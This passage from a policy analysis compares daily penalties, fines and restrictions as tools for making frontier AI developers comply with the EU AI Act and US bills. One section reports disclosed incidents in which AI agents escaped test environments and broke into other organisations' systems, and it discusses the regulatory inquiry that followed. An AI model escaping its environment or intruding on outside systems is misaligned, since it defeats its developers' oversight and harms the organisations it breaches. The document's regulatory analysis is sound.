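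Escalation therefore lets a regulator get the same result with much smaller fines. This is useful to the EPA, which would lose political support if it drove factories out of business over small leaks, but less useful to a regulator that is free to impose large penalties on rich companies.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Assuming all plants have the same costs, removing escalation would raise pollution damage by only about 21%. *A Sparse Grid Approach for the Nonparametric Estimation of High-Dimensional Random Coefficient Models* (2024) applies three statistical methods to the same data and estimates increases of 163%, 178% and 88%. By all four estimates, escalation reduces pollution. But doubling the fines for high priority violators would cut the damage by less than 3%, so making escalation steeper adds little to the benefit of having some.

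The study measures how many plants comply and how much they pollute, not how many days a fix takes. A 1997 study by Louis Nadeau measured how long American plants stayed in violation. It found that 10% more enforcement activity shortened violations by roughly 4–5%, but it did not compare rising penalties with flat ones.

### Drivers and demerit points

A reform of speeding penalties allowed a more direct comparison because it raised only fines for some offences, and both fines and demerit points for others. According to *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (2026), reoffending fell sharply where both rose and did not change where only fines rose.

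Demerit points build up with each offence, and a driver who gets enough of them can lose their licence and can't pay to get it back. The closest equivalent for a rich company would be a ban on a product after a series of breaches. However, drivers can sometimes avoid points by naming someone else as the driver, which could make reoffending look lower than it is.

Rising penalties also tend to do better in computer simulations. In *Who pays for urban environment management?* (2026), rising penalties make polluters comply even when the penalties start low, while fixed low penalties fail. But the simulation uses no enforcement data, and lower penalties oddly brought cooperation faster.

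### Parents and a small fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. In the fifth week, six of the centres, chosen at random, began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres rose from an average of 8 a week to 16, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. Lateness barely changed at the other four centres.

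Before the fine, the contract did not specify the consequences for parents who were often late. The centre might eventually have refused to take their child. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they would face.

Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment after the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested changes to it, and the managers agreed to let him phone them about the study. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) again found that lateness rose with the fine and did not fall when it ended. This time they had records for each family, which showed that the families who were late most often at the start also increased their lateness the most.

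Gneezy and Rustichini did not claim that every fine has this effect, and thought a very large one might well have stopped parents from being late at all. Their fine was the same for a tenth late pickup as for the first, so the experiment did not test escalation. It is more relevant to small daily penalties with a low maximum total. A developer that feared an order to withdraw its model might be relieved if the regulator chose such a penalty instead.

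### Governments that pay by the day

If a country disobeys a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the European Commission can take it back to the Court and ask for financial penalties. In 2005, in Case C-304/02, the Court imposed both a lump sum and a periodic penalty for the first time, on France. France had still not properly enforced fishing rules that protect young fish, 14 years after the Court first ruled against it.

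The Court of Justice (2005) held that it could impose both a lump sum and a periodic penalty on a country when a breach had lasted a long time and seemed likely to go on. The EU treaty let the Court impose "a lump sum or penalty payment", and thirteen governments had argued that "or" forced it to choose and that using both would punish one breach twice. The Court reasoned that both payments aim to make a country comply, but that a periodic penalty is particularly suited to ending a breach that would otherwise continue, while a lump sum reflects the harm done by past delay.

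The Commission had asked for a penalty of €316,500 a day, calculated by multiplying a base rate of €500 by 10 for seriousness, 3 for duration and 21.1 for France's ability to pay. The Court accepted the daily rate but applied it in six-month periods, at €57.8 million each, because better fisheries enforcement would take time to show results. It also imposed a lump sum of €20 million, which the Commission had not requested.

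Charging in blocks changes when France has an incentive to comply. It would owe nothing for a period if it complied by the last day, but if it missed that day by a week, it would save nothing by complying before the last day of the next period.

Later penalties have been larger, with mixed results. In October 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland abolished the chamber about nine months later, and in April 2023 the Court halved the rate because Poland had partly complied. But the EU was also holding back about €35 billion in recovery grants and loans until Poland changed its rules for judges. The withheld money was probably a stronger reason to act than the penalty, which came to less than €300 million over those nine months.

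Poland also faced a penalty of €500,000 a day from September 2021 for refusing to stop mining coal at Turów, near the Czech border. It kept the mine open and settled the dispute with the Czech Republic in February 2022.

Hungary has owed €1 million a day since June 2024 for breaking EU asylum rules, on top of a €200 million lump sum. The Commission can deduct unpaid penalties from a country's EU funds, so Hungary could not escape the cost by refusing to pay. By September 2026 the bill was around €1 billion, according to Sereg (2026), in *Miért fizet az állam napi egymillió eurós bírságot?*

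Hungary began to look for a way to end the EU's daily fines only after voters replaced Viktor Orbán's government. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, wants to end the penalty but keep strict border controls, while the Commission insists on full compliance with the Court's rulings. The two sides had not reached a deal as of 2 December, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026).

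Belgium responded much sooner to a smaller threat. The Commission asked the Court for a daily penalty because Belgium had not fully written an EU directive into its national law. EIPA's *Sharpening the Teeth of the Infringement Procedure* describes how Belgium kept adding the missing rules while the case was under way. By the hearing, only some provisions for the Brussels region were still missing. Agence Europe reported that the Court ordered Belgium to pay €5,000 a day for those.

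Falkner's *A causal loop?* (2018) examined all 32 judgments up to the end of 2016 in cases where the Commission had taken a country back to Court for disobeying an earlier ruling. She concluded that most of the breaches would not have ended, or at least not soon, without the penalties. But ten of the cases were still open at the end of 2016. She drew her conclusion from a close reading of the judgments, without a comparison group of countries that faced no penalty.

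The 32 cases are also unusual because they cover the most stubborn breaches and leave out many in which the threat worked. The Commission had roughly a hundred disobeyed judgments to choose from each year and took only a handful back to Court. In the early years, it withdrew a case as soon as the country complied.

Burelli (2023), in *The Deterrent Effect of Financial Sanctions Pursuant to Article 260(2) TFEU*, wanted to know which of 42 such judgments countries had obeyed, but found no comprehensive public data. Fifteen of the breaches could be fixed by changing a law, while the other 27 needed practical work, such as cleaning up illegal waste dumps or recovering unlawful state aid. She suspects penalties work better for the first kind. That is plausible, but these counts show only which breaches led to a second judgment, and testing her idea would require data on how countries responded.

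When a member state needs to do slow practical work to comply, the EU can use a penalty that shrinks as the work progresses. This rewards partial fixes, unlike the all-or-nothing daily penalty in the Dutch order against Grok.

### How far do these results apply to AI developers?

The factory study is most useful for breaches that a developer did not intend. In the study's model, violations happen by chance, and the plant decides only whether to fix them. A developer that finds a security flaw after releasing an AI system is in a similar position. The study is weak evidence about how to deter deliberate breaches, such as skipping a safety test to beat a competitor.

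The case for escalation is also weaker when a regulator oversees only a few companies. The EPA regulates many thousands of plants and can't tailor its penalties to each one's costs. A regulator with perhaps ten frontier developers could study each company's finances and, from the start, set a flat rate high enough to make it comply. Escalation would still help if the developer knew much more than the regulator about how hard a fix was. In the model, plants also can't avoid penalties by closing, whereas a developer can withdraw a product from one market and keep selling it elsewhere.

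Companies probably respond to financial penalties more reliably than governments do. A minister can win votes by defying the EU while taxpayers cover the penalty, and a later government may have to pay it. Falkner recommends faster enforcement partly so that the cost falls on the government responsible. Shareholders have more reason to object to costly noncompliance, though they may be unable to stop it at a company like Meta, whose founder controls most of the votes.

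The AI Act could eventually provide a better test. The same developer can face daily penalties over its chatbot but only fines over the underlying model, so researchers could compare how quickly it fixes each kind of breach. The comparison would be rough because the duties differ. It would also require the AI Office to publish when it found each breach, threatened a penalty and accepted a fix, even in cases where the company complied before it owed anything.

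## Are the penalties large and fast enough for frontier developers?

The penalties are probably not large and fast enough, at least for the fastest-growing developers. EU caps on fines depend on the previous year's turnover, so the largest fine the European Commission could have imposed on Anthropic in late 2026 was less than a day of the company's sales. That cap should rise about elevenfold in January 2027, but the delays are harder to fix. A case that moved as fast as the Commission's case against X would take about two years to reach a decision, and the developer may have replaced the model many times by then.

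### How long does a daily penalty take to match a fine?

With a turnover of €10 billion, Larkfield could owe at most about €1.37 million for each day of delay. At that rate, a periodic penalty takes months or years to match the largest one-off fines:

| Limit on the one-off fine | Where it applies | Largest fine for Larkfield | Days at the maximum daily rate to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | False information about an AI system | €100 million | 73 |
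| 3% | Most breaches of the AI Act | €300 million | 219 |
| 6% | Digital Services Act | €600 million | 438 |
| 7% | AI practices that the AI Act bans | €700 million | 511 |
| 10% | Competition law and the Digital Markets Act | €1 billion | 730 |

A fine is the larger threat when a breach lasts only a few weeks. If Larkfield disobeys an order for sixty days and then withdraws its product, it owes at most €82 million in periodic penalties, but it could face a fine of €300 million.

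Even the maximum daily rate may be too low to make Larkfield comply. In the earlier example, it earned €2 million a day by leaving out a safeguard. It could ignore the order, pay €1.37 million a day and still keep €630,000 a day. A penalty capped at 5% of the company's sales can exceed the gain from a breach only if that gain is less than 5% of sales.

Article 75c of the EU AI Act also lets the AI Office fine a company up to 3% of turnover for disobeying a corrective order. If Larkfield expected the maximum fine of €300 million on top of the daily penalty, it would profit from ignoring the order only if it could do so for more than about 476 days.

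### Compared with real sales

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, or about $185 million a day. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a stock market filing described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

California's maximum penalty for a single violation, $1 million, equals about eight minutes of those sales. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation equals 23 minutes. The Schatz–Warner figure of $250,000 a day equals two minutes of each day's sales.

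OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). That is about $109 million a day, so a $1 million penalty equals about 13 minutes of revenue.

An enforcer could find several violations in one case, but even 100 violations fined at $1 million each would cost Anthropic only about 13 hours of sales.

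The EU's alternative limit of €15 million, which applies when it is higher than 3% of turnover, is also small for a company of this size. *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) converts the quarterly figure to €15.1 billion, so €15 million is a little over two hours of revenue.

### Why last year's turnover is a poor guide

A percentage cap grows with the company, but the AI Act's cap can lag behind fast growth because it is based on revenue from the preceding financial year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue, for example, grew twelvefold in a year.

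Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was probably about $4.5 billion. It earned $2.6 billion in the first nine months. At the end of December its sales were running at $9 billion a year, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, so the last quarter is unlikely to have brought in more than about $2.25 billion.

On that basis, these are the limits for a penalty that the Commission sets in each year:

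| | Set in 2026, from 2025 turnover | Set in 2027, from 2026 turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | About $4.5 billion | At least $50 billion |
| Maximum fine at 3% | $135 million | $1.5 billion |
| The same fine in days of sales | 0.7 | 8 |
| Maximum daily penalty at 5% | $620,000 | $6.9 million |
| The same daily penalty as a share of daily sales | 0.3% | 3.7% |

Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's sales for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. The full-year figure assumes that fourth-quarter sales will at least match the third quarter's. The comparisons with sales use the third quarter of 2026. If sales keep growing in 2027, the new limits will be smaller relative to sales than the table suggests.

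A nominal 5% cap was therefore worth about 0.3% of Anthropic's sales in late 2026. The lag is smaller for OpenAI. If its third quarter of 2025 was typical of that year, a 5% cap was worth about 1.7% of its sales.

The lag in the turnover figure gives the Commission a reason to wait, since a decision against Anthropic in early January could carry a penalty eleven times as large as one in late December. This matters most for penalties the Commission could impose quickly, such as a fine for refusing to answer questions. In a long case, the turnover figure has time to catch up, but the breach may continue in the meantime.

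Lawmakers could reduce the lag by basing penalties on revenue from the latest four quarters. Anthropic's revenue for the four quarters to the end of September was about $35 billion, which would have allowed a daily penalty of nearly $5 million.

A penalty cap based on revenue also depends on how the company counts that revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated theirs differently, according to The Straits Times. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one developer counts everything customers pay through such a marketplace and another counts only the share it keeps, they could face different caps for the same sales.

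### What is a day of delay worth?

What matters for a daily penalty is the company's gain from delay, which could be much smaller than a day's revenue, or larger.

Suppose a safeguard would reduce Anthropic's sales by 2%, or $3.7 million a day. Its operating margin in the third quarter was 15%, excluding share-based pay and some charitable charges. If its costs fell in line with its sales, it would lose only about $550,000 a day in profit, so even the 2026 maximum penalty of $620,000 a day would be enough to make it comply.

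But a developer can't always cut its costs when it loses customers. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year. If it had already paid for the computing power and could not use it for anything else, the safeguard would cost it nearly the full $3.7 million a day. The Commission would then need the higher limit that applies from 2027.

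Some safety measures could cost more than 2% of sales. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. At the third quarter's rate, that is $9–13 million a day. If a regulator ordered a developer to screen its customers more strictly, the developer could lose more in daily sales than even the 2027 maximum penalty of $6.9 million a day.

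Delaying compliance may also protect a developer's lead over competitors, which doesn't show up in the current quarter's revenue. In November 2026, Anthropic was aiming to list its shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI was raising money at $1.25 trillion. If a delayed release led investors to value Anthropic even 0.1% lower, the company would lose $1.4 billion in value, about as much as the largest fine it could face in 2027.

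Investors might also punish a company formally found to have broken safety law, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on this. Meta's shares outperformed the market on the day of its €1.2 billion privacy fine.

### How soon could the first payment fall due?

The AI Office has to take more steps to collect a periodic penalty over a chatbot than the Commission takes to collect a fine over a model:

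| Stage | Periodic penalty over a chatbot (Article 75c) | Fine over a model (Article 101) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Requests for information, inspections | Requests for information, access to the model |
| Accusation | Preliminary findings, with the measures that the Office is considering | Preliminary findings |
| Defence | The company replies, and may offer commitments | The company has at least 21 days to reply, and can ask to see the file |
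| First decision | Finds a breach and gives the company a "reasonable period" to comply | Finds a breach and sets the fine |
| Second decision | Names a daily rate and the date it starts | None |
| Payment | After a further decision fixes the total | After the payment deadline, unless the company provides a guarantee or a court suspends the fine |

Article 75c does not say that the Office must wait for a missed deadline before setting a daily rate. The Office could arguably adopt the first two decisions together and start the penalty on the day after the compliance period ends. That would avoid a gap like that in Microsoft's case, where the penalty began to run almost 21 months after the original order.

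The wait could be a matter of weeks if the Office used a daily penalty to enforce a formal request for information or an order for corrective action, neither of which requires a finding of non-compliance.

Formal time limits are not the main cause of delay in Article 101 cases either. Under its 2026 rules of procedure, the European Commission limits a company's reply to 50 pages, excluding annexes, and need not consider late submissions. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel to evaluate a model without first inviting applications. A company can ask for more time, and arguments over confidential documents could add some weeks, but the rules don't require a case to last for years.

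Investigations and drafting have taken much longer. The Commission took almost two years to reach a decision against X, and 13 months to go from preliminary findings to a decision against AliExpress. If the AI Office opened a case against Larkfield's chatbot in January 2027 and moved as fast as the Commission did against X, it would find a breach in December 2028. With ninety days to comply, Larkfield would owe its first daily penalty in March 2029.

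Staffing may make it hard for the European Commission's AI Office to enforce faster. According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of its 140 staff members work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026.

### What if the developer has already replaced the model?

If Larkfield released a new model every month, it would release more than twenty during a case as long as X's, and perhaps one while still preparing its reply to the preliminary findings.

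Depending on its wording, an order may stop applying when a developer releases a new model. Suppose the AI Office finds that Larkfield's chatbot does not mark the images it generates, and orders Larkfield to correct this in "the chatbot running on Model 3". If Larkfield switches the chatbot to Model 4 before the deadline, it has obeyed the order even if Model 4 has the same fault. An order that covered the chatbot, whichever model it runs on, would still apply after the switch.

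EU competition decisions usually deal with the problem by forbidding a company to do anything with an equivalent effect. That works well if the regulator can easily recognise the effect. The AI Office could check in an afternoon whether Model 4's images carry the required marks. But to find out whether Model 4 could help someone build a weapon, the Commission might need months of new tests, and Larkfield could release Model 5 before they were finished.

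New releases weaken a fine less than they weaken periodic penalties. Larkfield can't escape a fine for Model 3 by retiring the model, because the Commission's five-year limit for imposing a fine starts only when the breach ends. But a fine that arrives two years later doesn't help the people who used Model 3 in the meantime, and it leads Larkfield to improve Model 5 only if the company expects the Commission to fine it again.

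The Commission can also reopen a closed case, for example if the company breaks a binding commitment or the risks from the model change significantly. This would help if Larkfield brought Model 3 back with new abilities. But the rule refers to the model in the original case, so Model 4 would probably need its own case.

Developers often keep selling access to old models after releasing new ones, so an order about Model 3 could still protect people long after Larkfield's own chatbot has switched to a newer model.

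A company that releases a new model every month will also struggle to persuade a court that it needs a year to add a simple safeguard. But some fixes require new training or research, which may take longer.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiry

The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic will be an early test of how fast it can act. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

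Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office considered them insufficient and sent the companies requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which is based on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in October that the Office had asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

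Virkkunen was speaking to the Commission's scientific panel of outside experts. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

The Commission had not announced formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the agents had broken into any EU-based organisations.

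The companies could argue that the AI Act does not cover the two incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents occurred during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers that.

The Commission has a reasonable reply, because Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if it began only after development had ended. The Commission's case would be stronger if an escaped model was already on sale, or if the same security weakness affected other models on sale.

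OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August. It could also argue, then, that the Commission can't punish it for conduct before that date. This argument would not protect it if its risk assessment or security remained inadequate afterwards.

Assuming that the Act applies, the Commission could use these penalties against either company as the developer of a model:

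| Stage | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Requests for information (current stage) | Fine a company for refusing to answer or giving false or incomplete answers |
| Evaluation of a model | Fine a company for refusing access |
| Urgent risk, before proceedings open | Order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market |
| Request to reduce a risk or restrict a model | Fine a company that does not carry out the measure |
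| Formal proceedings and preliminary findings | No penalty yet |
| Final decision | Fine a company for an intentional or negligent breach |
| Breach continues after the fine | Start another case |

Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. It does not have to prove that the company's security was poor.

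None of the penalties in the table grows by the day. Both companies still answered the October requests, so the risk of a fine, or the wish to look cooperative, was enough to get some reply within about two months. If the Commission finds the answers incomplete, it can ask again or prepare a fine, but it can't charge either company for each further day of delay. The AI Office could impose daily penalties only in a genuine investigation of ChatGPT or the Claude chatbot as AI systems, but the reported inquiry is about what happened while the companies were testing their models.

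## Which design suits which frontier AI obligation?

A daily penalty suits a duty that a developer can visibly finish, such as publishing a document or letting an evaluator test a model. A one-off fine suits a breach that is already over, such as a false statement. For duties that call for judgment, such as keeping model weights secure, a regulator should first order a specific measure and then charge the developer for each day it fails to comply. If a model could cause grave and irreversible harm, restricting or withdrawing it has to come before any financial penalty.

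| Duty | What fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| File a statement, publish a safety framework, hand over documents, give evaluators access | Daily penalty | Both sides can see when the developer has finished, and finishing sooner still helps |
| Assess a model before release | Fine, plus an order to assess the model or take it down | No payment can put the test before the release |
| Make no false statements | Fine, plus a daily penalty if the developer won't correct the record | The statement has already misled people |
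| Report incidents on time | Fine for lateness, with a daily penalty once the regulator demands a missing report | A liability that grows in secret discourages owning up |
| Keep security adequate | Specific order, then a daily penalty | Until someone defines "adequate", nobody knows which days count |
| Keep a dangerous model from causing catastrophe | Restriction or withdrawal, with penalties for disobeying | Money can't undo the harm |

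### Documents and access

Access to a model for testing may be the best candidate for a daily penalty. Under the European Commission's 2026 procedural rules, a decision demanding access must set out the technical means and a time limit, and it can specify how fast the model has to respond, so the developer can hardly claim not to know what to do. Yet if a model provider refuses, the Commission can only impose a one-off fine, not a daily penalty.

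*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. These two obligations call for different penalties because anyone can check whether a developer has published its framework, but it may take months to establish whether the developer has implemented it.

If the law sets the deadline, daily penalties can start without an order from a regulator. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would charge a developer $10,000 for each day it operates a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, ten times New York's rate. That is still very little for a large company, but the duty is only to file a form.

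### Breaches that are already over

California applies the same maximum to a missing document and a false statement. The FRONTIER Act instead treats each day of almost any violation of its transparency rules as a new violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. Courts would have to decide whether a false statement "continues" until the developer corrects it.

Daily penalties work badly for incidents that nobody else knows about. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If Larkfield missed that deadline and reported the incident 100 days later, it could owe as much as $100 million, which it would probably avoid by staying silent. Its incentive to stay silent grows each day as the potential penalty rises.

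*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a safe harbour that reduces penalties for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. The safe harbour would exclude some serious cases and cases of bad faith. A regulator could combine it with a large fine for concealment, so that reporting a violation late always costs a company less than hiding it.

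### Duties that call for judgment

Even a well-run safety programme can only reduce risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators therefore find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, and that the standard ends up close to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but short of an absolute duty. A daily penalty for "inadequate" security would be hard to justify for the same reason. Regulators could avoid this problem by tying the penalty to a named measure, so that the developer pays for refusing to carry it out and not for an accident.

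The FRONTIER Act includes part of this design. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verifier, which would report on their safety at least every six months and recommend corrections. A developer would have 14 days to describe how it was addressing the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. A developer that denied the verifier access or failed to respond would face daily penalties.

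But they would not apply to a developer that responded on time and rejected the advice. The government could then suspend or restrict the model if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines rather loosely as one that is "present or impending". The bill appears to have no specific order that a daily penalty could enforce for a serious weakness below that threshold.

### When restriction comes first

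A developer facing a daily penalty can keep selling a dangerous model and pay. Under the AI Act's rules for systems, quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), national authorities must restrict or withdraw a system if its operator doesn't correct it in the time allowed. That order of events is sensible for a fault that does limited damage in the meantime. For a model that could help someone release a pathogen, the restriction should start at once and last until the developer has fixed the problem. (For models, the Commission could use Article 93 or interim measures.)

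Under the FRONTIER Act, the US commerce secretary could suspend a model's deployment, internal use or development. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final one after at most 90, unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. This would address much of the problem of replaced models, but not a successor that Larkfield trained from scratch.

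A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". A company without one would owe up to $2 million a day, and a company that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Neither bill's monetary penalties would be enough by themselves to make the largest developers obey. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order is only about a twentieth of Anthropic's daily sales. If an order took all its models offline, obeying would cost the company far more than paying the penalty. The Act's other sanctions matter more here, because a court could order compliance and anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years.

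A government can sometimes stop a model without a daily penalty. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models. Roll Call reported that Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The restriction worked quickly but also cut off users the government had not meant to exclude.

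### What have companies, researchers and campaigners proposed?

Anthropic has moved towards stronger enforcement. In July 2025 it proposed civil penalties for material violations, with 30 days to fix them. A year later, it called for penalties that rise with repeated violations and scale with global revenue (Anthropic, 2026). Under the later proposal, a single long breach would cost more only if the regulator counted the delay as a repeat violation.

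The same framework also allows barring a developer from deploying further models until it corrects the violation, which may put more pressure on it to act quickly. This works like a daily penalty, except that nobody has to calculate the amount. A company that releases a model every month would have a release delayed within weeks, and the more it expects to earn from that model, the more each day of delay costs it.

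OpenAI wants less power for the regulator. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports "enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules but suggests no amounts. Under the proposal, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could deploy without penalty. A deadline for the regulator is fair, but this one would let a developer release an untested model if CAISI was too short-staffed to test it in time.

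Congress has been moving towards Anthropic's position. A House draft from June had daily penalties of up to $1 million per violation but relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over releases (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). The version introduced in July added the emergency orders. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

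Some researchers would put the main check before release. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* suggests licences as well as fines, phased in under an independent oversight body. With a licence, delay hurts the developer rather than the public, because the developer can't sell the model until it has done the required work. But a slow regulator would hold up safe models too.

The campaign groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI praised the kill-switch bill. In Europe, another campaign group, Pour Demain, has focused on staffing and wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that proposal and suggests that the AI Office could start by sending routine information requests to every company that signed its code of practice. It warns that if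 the Office accepts vague assurances in its first cases, developers will conclude that it wants to avoid confrontation.

### Setting the terms of a daily penalty

A periodic penalty should start on a calendar date named in the order that leaves the developer enough time to do the work. A uniform grace period is a poor substitute because thirty days is generous for publishing a document but may be too short for rebuilding a security system. Also, if a 30-day right to correct violations covered pre-release testing, a developer could release an untested model, test it within the month and owe nothing.

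The daily rate of a periodic penalty has to exceed what the developer gains from each day of delay. The developer will often supply this figure itself, because a company that asks a court to suspend an order usually says how much complying would cost, as TikTok did in Ireland.

A flat rate is enough for most documents, which cost little to finish. A rising rate is better kept for fixes that take a long time and for cases where the regulator can't estimate the gain from non-compliance.

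Any cap should apply to the daily rate, not the total. Once a penalty reaches a cap on the total, further delay adds nothing to it, as happened with Apple in the Dutch dating-app case. A scheduled review can keep the total proportionate and let the regulator consider a restriction if the penalty isn't working.

Somebody also has to decide when the breach has ended. A developer shouldn't certify its own fix, and a verifier it chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the good ones to developers. The FRONTIER Act would revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. If the evaluator confirms the fix, the penalty should end on the day the developer submitted it.

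During an appeal, the penalty can keep accruing while the money is held in a court account. Twitter paid a contempt penalty this way in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit (2023), a US appeals court, noted that it could order the money's return if Twitter won. Holding the money in court removes most of the financial benefit of a long appeal, a benefit WhatsApp has had in Ireland. A developer that wins should get its money back with interest. If a court upholds only part of the order, the developer should get back the share of the penalty attached to the parts that were overturned.

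### An example: closing a security gap in 14 days

Suppose any of Larkfield's 300 engineers can copy its model weights without anyone else's approval. The regulator gives Larkfield 14 days to limit copying to ten named people, require a second person's approval each time, and pass a test by outside security experts. After that, Larkfield owes €250,000 for each day it has not complied, and the daily rate doubles every two weeks.

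The table compares the doubling rate with a fixed fine of €300 million, which is 3% of Larkfield's annual turnover. It also shows the total if the daily charge could never exceed €1.37 million, the AI Act's limit for a company of this size. (EU law would not allow either version today, because securing the weights is a duty on models.)

| Days after the deadline | Charge for that day | Total at the doubling rate | Total with the daily limit | Fixed fine |
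|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | €1 million | €12.5 million | €12.5 million | €300 million |
| 60 | €4 million | €68.5 million | €49 million | €300 million |
| 90 | €16 million | €316.5 million | €90 million | €300 million |

The fine is larger until day 89, but it doesn't grow if Larkfield delays.

The doubling rate still has a serious weakness here. Suppose the new controls slow Larkfield's engineers down, so that each day of delay saves it €750,000. If it closed the security gap after 28 days of penalties, it would have saved €21 million and paid €10.5 million, and the weights would have been easy to steal for six weeks after the order.

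A starting rate of €1 million would have given Larkfield a reason to meet the deadline. Doubling then helps if the regulator has underestimated the gain. If a thief could use the gap tomorrow, the regulator should order Larkfield to disconnect the server immediately and allow the 14 days for the permanent fix.

Doubling a daily penalty has produced fast results at least once. In February 2023 a US judge held Twitter in contempt for not handing over data from Donald Trump's account in response to a search warrant. The judge gave it until 5 p.m. that day to comply and set a penalty of $50,000 a day, doubling daily. Twitter ended up owing $350,000, according to the law firm ZwillGen, which matches three days of penalties. Twitter's lawyer had said the company could meet the deadline, so the case shows how doubling can shorten a delay when the task is easy, but not how it would work for a fix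 that takes months.

Penalties that keep doubling soon become absurdly large. In a passage quoted by Law & Crime, the appeals judges acknowledged that Twitter would have owed more than the world's annual output after about a month. A Russian penalty against Google did exceed that amount. It began in 2020 at 100,000 roubles a day, because Google had blocked pro-government YouTube channels, and doubled every week. By October 2024 it had reached about 2 undecillion roubles (a 2 followed by 36 zeros), according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fines Google $2.5 Decillion Over YouTube Bans* (2024).

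Google had not restored the channels. ABA Journal's *Google fined $20 decillion by Russian court* notes that Google's Russian subsidiary had filed for bankruptcy in 2022 after the authorities seized its assets. The two headlines give different dollar figures, but both are far more than Google could pay. Once a company owes more than it could ever pay, another day of delay costs it nothing, just as if the penalty had reached a cap.

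### Is it fair to charge by the day?

A specific order avoids Microsoft's complaint that it had to pay for missing an undisclosed target. But writing one takes more work, and the regulator may choose the wrong measure. The regulator should therefore let the developer propose, before the deadline, an alternative that meets the same test.

A fast-growing penalty can also deter a company from using its right to a hearing. Before handing over Trump's data under a warrant, Twitter wanted a court to decide whether it could tell him about the warrant. The judge made it hand over the data first, a disclosure that no court could undo, even if it later refunded the penalty. The D.C. Circuit approved because the criminal investigation was urgent and the warrant was separate from the order not to tell Trump.

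The same distinction matters for AI developers. If Larkfield restricts access to its weights and later wins its appeal, it can loosen the controls again, so it is fair to let the penalty run during the appeal. But if it is ordered to give outsiders a copy of the weights, winning later would do little to undo the disclosure, so a judge should be able to pause the penalty for a few days to consider the objection.

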